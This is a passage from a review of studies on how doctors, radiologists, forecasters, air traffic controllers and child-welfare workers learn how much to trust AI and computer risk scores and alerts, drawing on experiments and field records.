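Experience does not reliably improve estimates in other areas of medicine either. *Generating pre-test probabilities* gave the same written scenarios to 819 doctors in Australia and Britain. About 55% came within 20% of the correct risk for heart disease and stroke, but only 6.7% did so for blood clots in the leg. No characteristic of the doctors' education or practice substantially predicted accuracy. The doctors may rarely have learned the outcomes of similar patients, so the study tests clinical experience with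 whatever feedback doctors ordinarily get.

### Feedback on difficult cases

Experiments with trainee doctors help to distinguish a lack of feedback from a failure to learn from it. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) asked 69 first-year general practice residents to diagnose 12 written cases and rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After each case, a randomly chosen half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis.

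The cases were hard, and residents got about 42% of the available marks. Feedback did not bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. On cases they diagnosed wrongly, average confidence was nearly the same with feedback (5.1) as without (5.3). On cases they diagnosed correctly, it was 5.9 with feedback and 6.5 without, and in an exploratory analysis, residents with feedback were significantly more underconfident on these cases. These residents seem to have learned that they were often wrong, but not on which cases, and so became less sure even of their correct diagnoses.

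The residents probably could not have learned more. Each case was a different disease, so finding out that one patient had scarlet fever did not help them judge whether the next had multiple sclerosis. Only information about how well they were doing in general carried over. In an earlier experiment that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, feedback on easy cases improved calibration, but a doctor could have become well calibrated in that experiment by being confident every time. The residents' loss of confidence resembles the mistrust that spread between types of question in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game.

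Feedback worked better when the same categories recurred. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, four for each of five diagnoses. Immediately afterwards, they diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. Accuracy was 65% for interns who had been told only whether they were right, 68% for those who had also received an explanation, and 49% for those who had received no feedback.

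Average confidence also moved closer to accuracy. Interns without feedback were 57% confident and 49% correct, while those who had learned only whether they were right were 64% confident and 65% correct. The gap narrowed mainly because they became much better at reading X-rays and only slightly more confident. Staal and colleagues' own measure of calibration, which is how closely interns' confidence tracked their accuracy, improved on easy cases but stayed close to zero on difficult ones. The test included only two difficult cases, so the result for those is fragile, though it agrees with Kuhn's.

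### Learning by example and learning by concept

In another randomised trial, medical students had to revise a probability after seeing a test result, a task close to using an AI confidence score. Brush, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, assigned students to one of three groups, and 61 completed the trial. One group watched an 18-minute video on how to adjust an initial probability according to the strength of the test. Another worked through 27 patients, nine for each of three diseases, and learned the most likely diagnosis after each. A control group read briefly about the diseases.

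At least a day later, students estimated the probability of disease in new patients before and after seeing a test result. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the change that probability theory required and the change students made. A positive number means they changed their estimates too little.

| Group | Diseases from the training | A new disease | All cases |
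|---|---|---|---|
| Video about the concepts | 1.2 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| 27 examples | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Brief reading only | 3.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

The students who had worked through examples did no better overall than the controls. The video group did better, mainly on the disease that nobody had studied. The figure of 0.4 makes this group look more accurate than it was, because excessive and insufficient changes partly cancel out. Without that cancellation, its average error was about 1.5 points, still less than half that of the other groups. All the differences were small, since even the controls did surprisingly well.

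Brush and colleagues acknowledge that nine examples of a disease are very few for learning how much a test result should change a probability. The feedback was also a diagnosis rather than a probability, so students had to infer the strength of the test from a handful of patients. Many workers learn under fairly similar conditions, but the study leaves open whether several hundred examples would have helped.

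Brief instruction has also worked outside medicine. *Developing expert political judgment* describes forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. In these tournaments, a tutorial of less than an hour on judging probabilities improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Practice also helped, largely independently of the tutorial. The tutorial's benefit fits the pooled finding that task information improves performance more reliably than outcome feedback alone, although the tutorial taught general principles rather than the value of particular cues.

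Besides watching the video, Brush's concept group saw each diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people it classifies correctly) during the final test. The other groups did not see these numbers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the video from the effect of seeing the numbers. This matters less for a hospital introducing an AI score, because the hospital could provide both.

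## Experiments with professionals using AI scores on real cases

A radiologist who sees an AI's "70%" beside a scan and raises their own estimate is using the score, but to learn from experience how informative the score is, they also need to see the outcomes of cases. The main experiments in which radiologists judge real scans with AI output mostly don't provide those outcomes. The training studies did provide outcomes to doctors, but they didn't include AI.

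### Feedback between two rounds of prostate scans

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists some feedback. They asked eight practising radiologists to look for clinically significant prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist read 75 scans. For each scan, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

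At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page summarising their first-round results and had to answer a question about it. The page showed their accuracy before and after seeing the AI's answers, and the AI's own accuracy. It also showed how many times they had changed their minds and whether the changes were right. The radiologists then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first round, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. The AI displayed only "cancer" or "no cancer" and an outline of any suspicious area, with no confidence score.

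| Scans | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 scans | 69.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Second round, 100 scans | 76.0% | Not measured | 69.6% |
| The 50 scans in both rounds | 70.0% | 62.5% | 65.7% in the first round, 64.7% in the second |

Accuracy on the shared scans hardly changed after the feedback, with no sign of improvement. Eight people reading 50 scans were too few to rule out a change of several points in either direction.

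In the first round, radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They switched to its answer in only 37 of these (20%), although it was right in 109 (60%). They showed some judgment about when to switch, doing so in 27% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 11% where it was wrong.

Final agreement with the AI rose from 75.5% in the first round to 78.4% in the second, but the feedback may not have contributed to the rise. In the second round, the radiologists saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, which could have drawn them towards it. The AI was also right more often on the second set of scans, so agreement would probably have risen a little anyway.

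The feedback gave any one radiologist only weak evidence that the AI was better. The average radiologist had disagreed with the AI about 23 times, and the AI had been right in about 14 of those cases. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the AI would still occur about one time in five, so a radiologist could reasonably attribute it to luck. The page also showed how often the radiologist had changed their mind, but apparently not how often they had wrongly refused to, which was about ten times for the average radiologist.

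Even the pooled results leave some doubt about whether the AI was better. Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval of 65% to 74% for its first-round accuracy, as if it had made 400 separate judgments, but it judged only 75 scans, which implies an interval of about 59% to 80%.

Because the AI gave no scores, radiologists could learn only how reliable it was overall. In Li and Steyvers's terms, the feedback could change baseline trust but not sensitivity to the score. Trust does not seem to have risen. The radiologists rated it 3 out of 5 on average after the first round and 2.5 after the second, though with eight people that difference means little. Some suggested that the AI display a probability of malignancy.

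The reference diagnoses were unusually reliable because every test scan had a biopsy result. But the test set therefore left out patients whom doctors had not sent for a biopsy. About 31% of the patients had significant cancer, which may be a higher rate than among everyone who has a scan.

### Chest X-rays with a probability for each finding

A much larger experiment had the opposite gap, giving radiologists scores but no outcomes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. In some readings, the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each of several findings, and in some they also saw the patient's clinical history. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025)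 describes the data, which are public under the name Collab-CXR.

Most of the radiologists read 60 patients once each, using the AI for half of the patients. Another 33 read the same 60 patients with and without the AI, and with and without the history, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the judgment of five specialists as the standard, counting a finding as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. By that standard, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists on the two main findings, which were cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. When the standard was instead the average opinion of the other participants, the AI did better than only 43% of the radiologists.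 The main results about AI assistance held under both standards, but the AI's performance relative to the radiologists depended heavily on whose opinions set the standard.

Radiologists clearly used the AI scores, since seeing them reduced the average gap between the radiologist's estimate and the AI's by about 18%. But the radiologists' estimates came no closer to the specialists' standard on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The scores made the estimates more accurate when they were close to zero and less accurate when they were in the middle of the range.

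Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with an equation that, like Li and Steyvers's, works in log-odds:

log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of radiologist's own estimate

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For example, a radiologist's own estimate might be 20%, and the AI's score might be six times more likely when the finding is present than when it is absent.

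1. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, and multiplying by 0.88 gives −1.22.
2. The AI's evidence is ln 6 = 1.79, and multiplying by 0.26 gives 0.47.
3. The sum is −0.75, so the final estimate is about 32%.

The correct answer would be 60% if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's. Both have looked at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps and some discount is justified. But even in a version of the model that allows for the overlap, the weight on the AI is only 0.53, when the correct value would be 1.

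Giving the scores too little weight can't explain why they sometimes did harm, because someone who underuses good evidence still moves in the right direction. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own. The two main findings were present in about 15% of cases on average, so a score of 30% looks like evidence that the finding is there. But suppose a radiologist has already read the X-ray and put the probability at 50%. The AI's 30% is based on the same image, so the radiologist should usually lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the score as fresh evidence raises it instead, to about 56% with the weights above.

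The model predicted that radiologists would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and seeing the AI's output did increase their error in those readings. Their error fell substantially in the 25% of readings where the model predicted an improvement, and rose slightly in the rest, where the model made no clear prediction. These effects almost exactly cancel out.

The radiologists received some task information before starting. They read about the AI's performance on various findings and how it compared with radiologists, and they saw 50 example X-rays with its output. They gave the AI little weight, even though by the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate. A general description of an AI's accuracy is apparently not enough to teach people how to combine its scores with their own judgment. The experiment did not test a table of accuracy by score band, and even then a radiologist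 could not learn from such a table how much the score reflects what they have already seen.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that diagnoses improved as the experiment went on, although radiologists became faster. The procedure never showed radiologists the specialists' answers, so this result is consistent with people needing outcomes to learn. In Karelaia and Hogarth's pooled studies, people who had practised did particularly well with overlapping cues. Experience with outcomes might therefore correct the mistake, but the benefit is limited because the AI alone ranked a case with the finding above one without it in about 85% of pairs, and the best combination of AI and radiologist did so in 88%.

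The experiment also gives a little evidence about stakes. The researchers randomly offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it did not significantly change the results, though a bonus is very different from responsibility for a patient. As a group, the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so working on old cases probably did not make them careless.

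### Influence on follow-up decisions

An AI score can predict a professional's decision very well without having influenced it. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* analysed 40,285 decisions from Collab-CXR and found that the odds of a radiologist recommending treatment or follow-up were about 16 times as high when the AI's confidence was above its median as when it was below.

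This mostly shows that the AI and the radiologists noticed the same illnesses. The AI's confidence here is the probability that the patient has a finding, and patients with a high probability are more likely to need follow-up. Radiologists who had not seen the score also gave higher estimates for those patients.

Comparing readings with and without the AI better isolates its influence. Among readings with the clinical history, showing the AI multiplied the odds of follow-up by 1.56 when its confidence was high and by 0.88 when it was low. If radiologists would otherwise have followed up 40% of the high-confidence patients and 10% of the low-confidence patients, showing the AI would change these rates to about 51% and 9%. This influence is substantial but far smaller than the factor of 16.

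Patel also found that radiologists with significant experience with AI recommended follow-up less often, with odds about half those of other radiologists. They might have learned that AI tools raise too many alarms. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.91, and radiologists who choose to work with AI may have already differed from the others.

The AI's benefit varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved on the main findings. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data and found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. This makes sense because radiologists deciding whether to follow a score need some idea of how likely they are to be right without it. The finding is only a correlation,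 but it suggests that hospitals should tell radiologists about their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

### Mammograms on which the AI was wrong

Researchers studying how people respond to AI errors often choose cases on which the AI fails. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* is a news report on a University of Nottingham study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers judged mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100, displaying only scores of 10 or more.

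Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less intently with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The absence of an AI mark, which is itself a kind of score, appears to have reassured them.

Even on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. In one of these cases, the AI's highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have taken 35% to mean the area was probably harmless, which would mean they were using the score and not just the mark.

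However, readers might have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would also make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The two explanations are hard to separate because the unaided round always came first. If readers detected fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI had correctly marked in the second round than in the first, that would suggest general reluctance.

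Forty of the 60 cases were cancers, whereas in a screening programme fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Of the 20 cases that the AI labelled negative, 14 (70%) were cancers. Suppose instead that a clinic screens 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, with an AI that correctly classifies 90% of the women with cancer and 90% of those without. About one in 1,300 of the women it labels negative will have cancer.

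Readers who relaxed when the AI found nothing were therefore badly wrong in the test, but the same habit would nearly always lead to the right answer in that clinic. The study is good evidence that a missing mark can make a reader overlook a cancer. It does not show that readers trust the AI too much in ordinary work, because its cases were unrepresentative, the problem Brunswik described. Even if readers had been told the outcomes, they would have learned from these cases that the AI misses a third of cancers and that most of its negative results are wrong.

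### Confidence and expertise with language models

An AI that gives reasons adds another cue, which may be misleading. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time using radiologists' written descriptions, while GPT-4o, an older model, was right 27% of the time using the images themselves.

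When the model was more confident, the odds of what the researchers call adequate interaction were 3.8 times as high. The term presumably means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. This result does not establish that readers used the model's confidence. If confident suggestions were more often right, even a reader who accepted every suggestion would have done better with the confident ones. The study would have to show that high confidence made readers more likely to accept suggestions, and that this effect grew as they gained experience.

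Better reasons from the model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a type of sarcoma with a persuasive account of the scan, and four of five readers accepted it. A worker who sees both a confidence score and fluent reasons might give too much weight to the reasons, particularly if the reasons sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong.

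Readers with more expertise in chest imaging had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion. Such expertise can protect people before they have learned anything about an AI system, because they can recognise a bad diagnosis without knowing how often the model is wrong. The model's confidence was also more weakly associated with success among experts, which could mean that they relied more on their own judgment.

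### Seven batches of chest X-rays

Most of these experiments are too short to show how people's use of AI develops. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* followed five radiologists as they read 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports in seven successive batches. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the acceptability of the drafts rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

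The radiologists evidently adapted to the drafts, but reading time and overall acceptability cannot show whether they learned how reliable the AI was or just grew used to it. Reading time also fell in Collab-CXR, with no sign of better diagnoses. If radiologists had learned which drafts to trust, they would have accepted more of the good ones without accepting more of the bad ones. Overall acceptability could just as well have risen because they had become less demanding.

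### What readers had a chance to learn

The table compares what readers could have discovered about each AI.

| Experiment | Readers | Cases per reader with AI | AI output | Outcomes that readers saw | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, prostate | 8 | 75, then 100 | Yes or no, with an outline | Totals, once | 31%, then 32% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest | 227 | 30 to 60 patients | Probability of each finding | None | About 15% for the main findings |
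| AuntMinnie, mammography | 10 | 60 | Marks with scores | None described | 67% |
| AuntMinnie, language models | 10 | 100 | Suggested diagnosis with reasons | None described | Not stated |
| *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* | 5 | Up to 756 | Draft report | Not stated | Not stated |

Chen and colleagues gave feedback but no score, and Agarwal and colleagues did the reverse. A direct test of cue learning among professionals would need to combine confidence scores with outcomes over time.

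Adding outcomes to the existing designs would not be enough. The radiologists who returned for four sessions each saw 60 different patients. If a tenth of the scores for a particular finding fell in one band, each radiologist would see only six patients in that band, and telling 90% accuracy from 80% requires 86 outcomes.

Researchers also choose cases for purposes that conflict with learning. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examined how the order of human and AI judgments affects decisions, and showed participants an AI's likelihoods for 40 X-rays of dogs. The researchers included more of the images that experts had disagreed on, to make any effect of the AI easier to detect. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) had radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, shown with an AI's probability. It reports that explaining the probability with a heat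 map helped. Only seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. That share may be closer to ordinary work, but seven lesions are far too few for radiologists to learn how often the AI catches one.

A better experiment would randomly assign professionals to see either every outcome or none, over several hundred cases in their usual proportions. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would be a good measure of learning. If outcomes teach professionals how informative a score is, the group that sees them should move its weight on the AI towards the correct value and stop treating the score as independent evidence.

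Fraud analysts, intelligence analysts and moderators would need their own versions of this experiment, because their evidence may overlap with the AI's to a different degree than in radiology. A fraud system, for example, may use patterns across thousands of accounts that an analyst never sees. Its score would then overlap less with the analyst's evidence, so ignoring the overlap would do less harm, but underweighting the score would waste more information.

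Moderators are closer to the radiologists in Collab-CXR, because they often judge the same material as the AI and their accuracy is measured against other people's opinions. But they work much faster. A moderator who decides 500 cases in an eight-hour day has under a minute for each, while the radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient. Haste might make moderators rely more on the score.

Intelligence analysts would be the hardest to study. They make about 19 forecasts a year, so an experiment with new questions would take decades to produce enough outcomes. Using old questions would be quicker, but the analysts might remember what happened.

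## Observation of deployed scores and alerts

Weather forecasters, air traffic controllers and child-welfare workers have used computer forecasts, alerts and risk scores for years, long enough to see the hundreds of cases that the radiology experiments could not supply. Their recorded decisions also had real consequences. But as with the radiologists' follow-up decisions, the seriousness of a case may explain both a high score and the worker's decision.

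### Weather forecasters and a new hurricane model

Weather forecasters work in conditions similar to those in the laboratory. They make many forecasts, they see the outcome within hours or days whatever they predicted, and it is usually clear whether they were right. They are also the standard example of well-calibrated professionals, since when US forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains roughly 30% of the time.

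According to the National Weather Service's *NBM5.0 Q&A Webinar Notes*, US forecasters begin with the National Blend of Models, a statistical combination of many computer forecasts, and edit it where they see a need. *Verification of the National Blend of Models* explains that the service routinely compares the skill of the human forecasts with that of the guidance. This comparison shows whether the edits help, which the forecasters' accuracy alone cannot show. If a forecaster's temperatures are wrong by 2 degrees on average and the unedited blend is wrong by 1.5, the edits are making the forecasts worse. A hospital could likewise compare its radiologists' accuracy with the accuracy they would have had if they had accepted every AI answer.

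In 2025, hurricane forecasters had to decide how much weight to give a new cue, an AI model from Google DeepMind. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the National Hurricane Center and its partners tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions, and began to use them as guidance during the season as forecasters gained experience. DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of the Atlantic season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The Center's official forecast came second, ahead of a bias-corrected combination of the best physics-based models. CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that the official track forecasts also beat their 2020–2024 average at every lead time.

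The forecasters therefore did better than the best conventional guidance but worse than the newest model. They may have given that model too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did with their AI. However, nobody knew beforehand which model would perform best, so it was sensible to rely on several in a first season.

The following year is a fairer test, because by then forecasters had seen a full season of results. Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Even after a year of prompt and complete feedback, forecasters would have produced better tracks on average by copying the model. They may have had reasons other than slow learning for not doing so, such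 as avoiding large changes between successive forecasts when people are deciding whether to evacuate.

They also had fewer independent cases than the number of forecasts suggests. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, count 13 tropical storms in the 2025 Atlantic season, five of which became hurricanes. The Center issues many forecasts for each storm, but a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm will get many of that storm's forecasts wrong. How much forecasters learn about a model therefore depends more on the number of storms than on the number of forecasts.

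Average track error does not show whether forecasters can tell which of the model's forecasts will be wrong. If they can, they could beat the model by overriding only those forecasts. They may have the most to add in extreme weather, because blending many models weakens the signal when only a few of them predict a major event. The *Webinar Notes* explain that fixing this requires many extreme cases, which are rare. Forecasters learning when to override the blend face the same shortage.

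### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer projects that two aircraft will come too close. Many of these alerts are false, and laboratory research predicts that people will respond less to alerts as false ones become more common (the "cry-wolf effect"). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes an experiment in which student pilots performed a task similar to controlling an aircraft while an alert helped them watch for other traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and did better on the flying task.

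The effect did not appear in operational records. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, and judged 47% of the alerts to be false. Where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other.

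Controllers were watching the radar themselves and often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. The student pilots had a demanding second task and presumably depended on the alert more. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the AI's marks is like the controllers. A moderator who opens only posts a system has flagged is closer to the student pilots, so the controllers' good record is little reason to expect the same of that moderator.

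The study could also have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. The five facilities had about 263 true alerts in total, or 53 each on average. If controllers at one facility responded to 85% of its true alerts, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The false-alert rates also weren't assigned at random. Crowded airspace might produce more false alerts and also keep controllers more attentive, which would hide the effect.

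Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated a higher share of nuisance alerts, at 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities. They based this on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. This method is reasonable for counting unhelpful alerts, but it cannot test for a cry-wolf effect because a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance.

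False alerts can be far more common than in either American study. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false. With only two real conflicts in that time, controllers could not learn from outcomes which alerts to respond to. Checking every alert could still be right if missing a real conflict is more than about 157 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

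### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child abuse or neglect, meaning refer it for investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version used administrative records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

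The county later discovered that a fault had given the model incorrect inputs, often zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people can override a mistaken score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underrated reports for services, compared with 15% of the rest, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

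The workers clearly used information other than the score. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. But this does not show that they had learned to recognise a wrong score. Someone who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, because the underrated cases were more serious and the records showed it.

Other results show that the tool had some influence on workers. After the launch, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports that should have carried the flag, while the overall rate stayed around 45%. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the records and found a similar shift among workers who had handled at least 500 reports both before and after the launch, so a change of staff is unlikely to explain it.

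In their main regression, the change was concentrated among these highest-risk reports. Across the rest of the range, decisions followed the score about as closely as they had before workers could see it. The increase also appeared where the fault had removed the flag, so the need for a supervisor's approval cannot explain all of it, though most of these reports still had fairly high displayed scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, the score influenced which cues workers used, but they did not learn from it what its values meant.

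The two analyses appear to disagree about reports that the tool flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in 57% of them, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, and took this as evidence that workers could resist a mistaken flag. In the reanalysis, a mistaken flag raised the odds of an investigation by a factor of about 2.4 compared with similar reports without one, and the resulting investigations were less likely to prove necessary. Both findings could be true if workers partly resisted the mistaken flags. But the reanalysis had only 41 mistakenly flagged reports, and the increase in investigations did not meet its threshold for statistical significance.

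The fault was also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict which scores it had affected. The reports with wrong scores may therefore have differed from the others in ways that influenced workers. Many of the workers had been trained to make these decisions without a score. New staff who have always had a score might be less able to notice what it misses, but a study of the first 17 months cannot show whether they are.

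### Influence that fades with use

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) summarizes an independent evaluation of a similar period, which the county commissioned from Stanford University. The evaluation found that the tool's launch increased the share of investigated children who turned out to need further help, but that this improvement became somewhat smaller over the following 18 months. The investigators who judged this need did not see the score, so it could not have influenced their judgments directly.

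The table shows how often workers screened in children at each level of risk after the launch.

| Risk level | Share of children screened in |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

Workers investigated more often as the score rose, but they dismissed about four in ten reports at the highest level and investigated nearly a third at the lowest. It is hard to say how much the score influenced these decisions, because more serious reports would probably have led to more investigations anyway. The county also changed its rules on home visits and gave call screeners a larger part in the decision when it introduced the tool.

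More recent evidence comes from a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation that let teams see the score only in morning meetings. They report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk children, mainly in the early months. The effect then faded, although teams seem to have consulted the score more often over time.

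Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned what they could from the score, stopped taking it seriously, or continued to use a model that had become less accurate. Workers probably had not learned from outcomes how useful the score was. They joined screening teams only several times a month and discussed up to four reports each time. A worker who attended four meetings a month and discussed four reports at each would see about 190 reports a year. Since about 2% of cases led to a removal within two years, perhaps four of those reports would lead to one, in some cases long after the worker had forgotten the score.

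Haim and Vaithianathan's evidence of fading influence is also limited, because they did not have reliable records of which meetings held before the tool was introduced took place in the morning. They therefore could not confirm that morning and afternoon teams had behaved alike before then.

Recordings of similar meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, suggest how people can regularly consult a score without changing their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score. These teams discussed each report, then opened the score, which they were supposed to consider before making a final decision.

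When the score matched their own judgment, caseworkers moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained it away, for instance by pointing out that the tool relied on a family's past and not on the current report. They found middling scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both decisions shifted towards investigation.

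Caseworkers sometimes made a game of guessing the score before they opened it, and they expected high scores for families with long histories. They had evidently formed ideas about what raised the score, some of which were wrong. Some caseworkers admitted that they did not know what the score meant, even though the screen showed the predicted chance of removal at every score. That chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The caseworkers never discussed these figures, which are much like the table of accuracy by score band that the pooled laboratory studies seem to support.

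One reason may be that the score predicted removal within two years, while they had to decide whether the current report justified an investigation. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the score and the participant's judgment were both about whether the AI's answer was right. Workers who have to decide something other than what a score predicts may understand the score perfectly and still have good reasons to set it aside.

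Very high scores do seem to change decisions elsewhere. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Random assignment means differences in severity cannot explain these results. But supervisors could have reacted to the highest scores from the first day, so the results are not evidence of learning.

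### Hospital alerts and ranked queues

Hospital alerts raise a further problem, because a successful response can make a correct alert look false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone treats them, and the software flags 16 of them but also raises 98 false alarms. About 14% of its alerts are correct. If prompt treatment saves eight of the 16, staff will see only eight patients deteriorate after 114 alerts, and only about 7% of the alerts will seem correct. The opposite happened in Hogarth's story of the physician who spread typhoid, where the response made bad predictions look good.

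Comparing patients just above and just below the level that triggers an alert would show how much the alert itself influences staff, since the patients' condition should be nearly the same. Haim and Vaithianathan made a similar comparison at the boundaries between colours on their county's screen. Cases just on the red side of the orange-red boundary were investigated more often than those just on the orange side, although the underlying risk was almost identical. Most of the other boundaries had no clear effect. This method can isolate the influence of a colour or an alert near a boundary, but not whether staff understand scores further away from it.

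Fraud and moderation teams often work through a queue that the software has sorted from highest score to lowest. They may never reach the low scores, so they cannot learn how many bad cases are among them. The mix of cases they do see depends on how busy they are. For example, a fraud team might use system C, the overconfident system from the first section. On a busy day, analysts have time only for cases scored 99%, and 90% of those turn out to be fraud. On a quiet day, they also review an equal number scored 80%, half of which are fraud, so the overall share of fraud among the cases they review drops to 70%. The analysts could easily conclude that the system had deteriorated. Reporting results separately for each score band would prevent this mistake.

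### Radiologists after two years with AI

Using an AI for a long time may also change how well people judge without it. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* compared three readings of the same 980 chest scans by the same three senior radiologists. The first readings were their original reports, from before they had used AI on chest scans. They then used an AI tool to look for lung nodules (small growths) for about 26 months. For the study, they stopped using the tool and reread the scans, then reread them again after three more months without AI.

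| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original reports, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Just after 26 months of AI use | 260 (26.5%) |
| After three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

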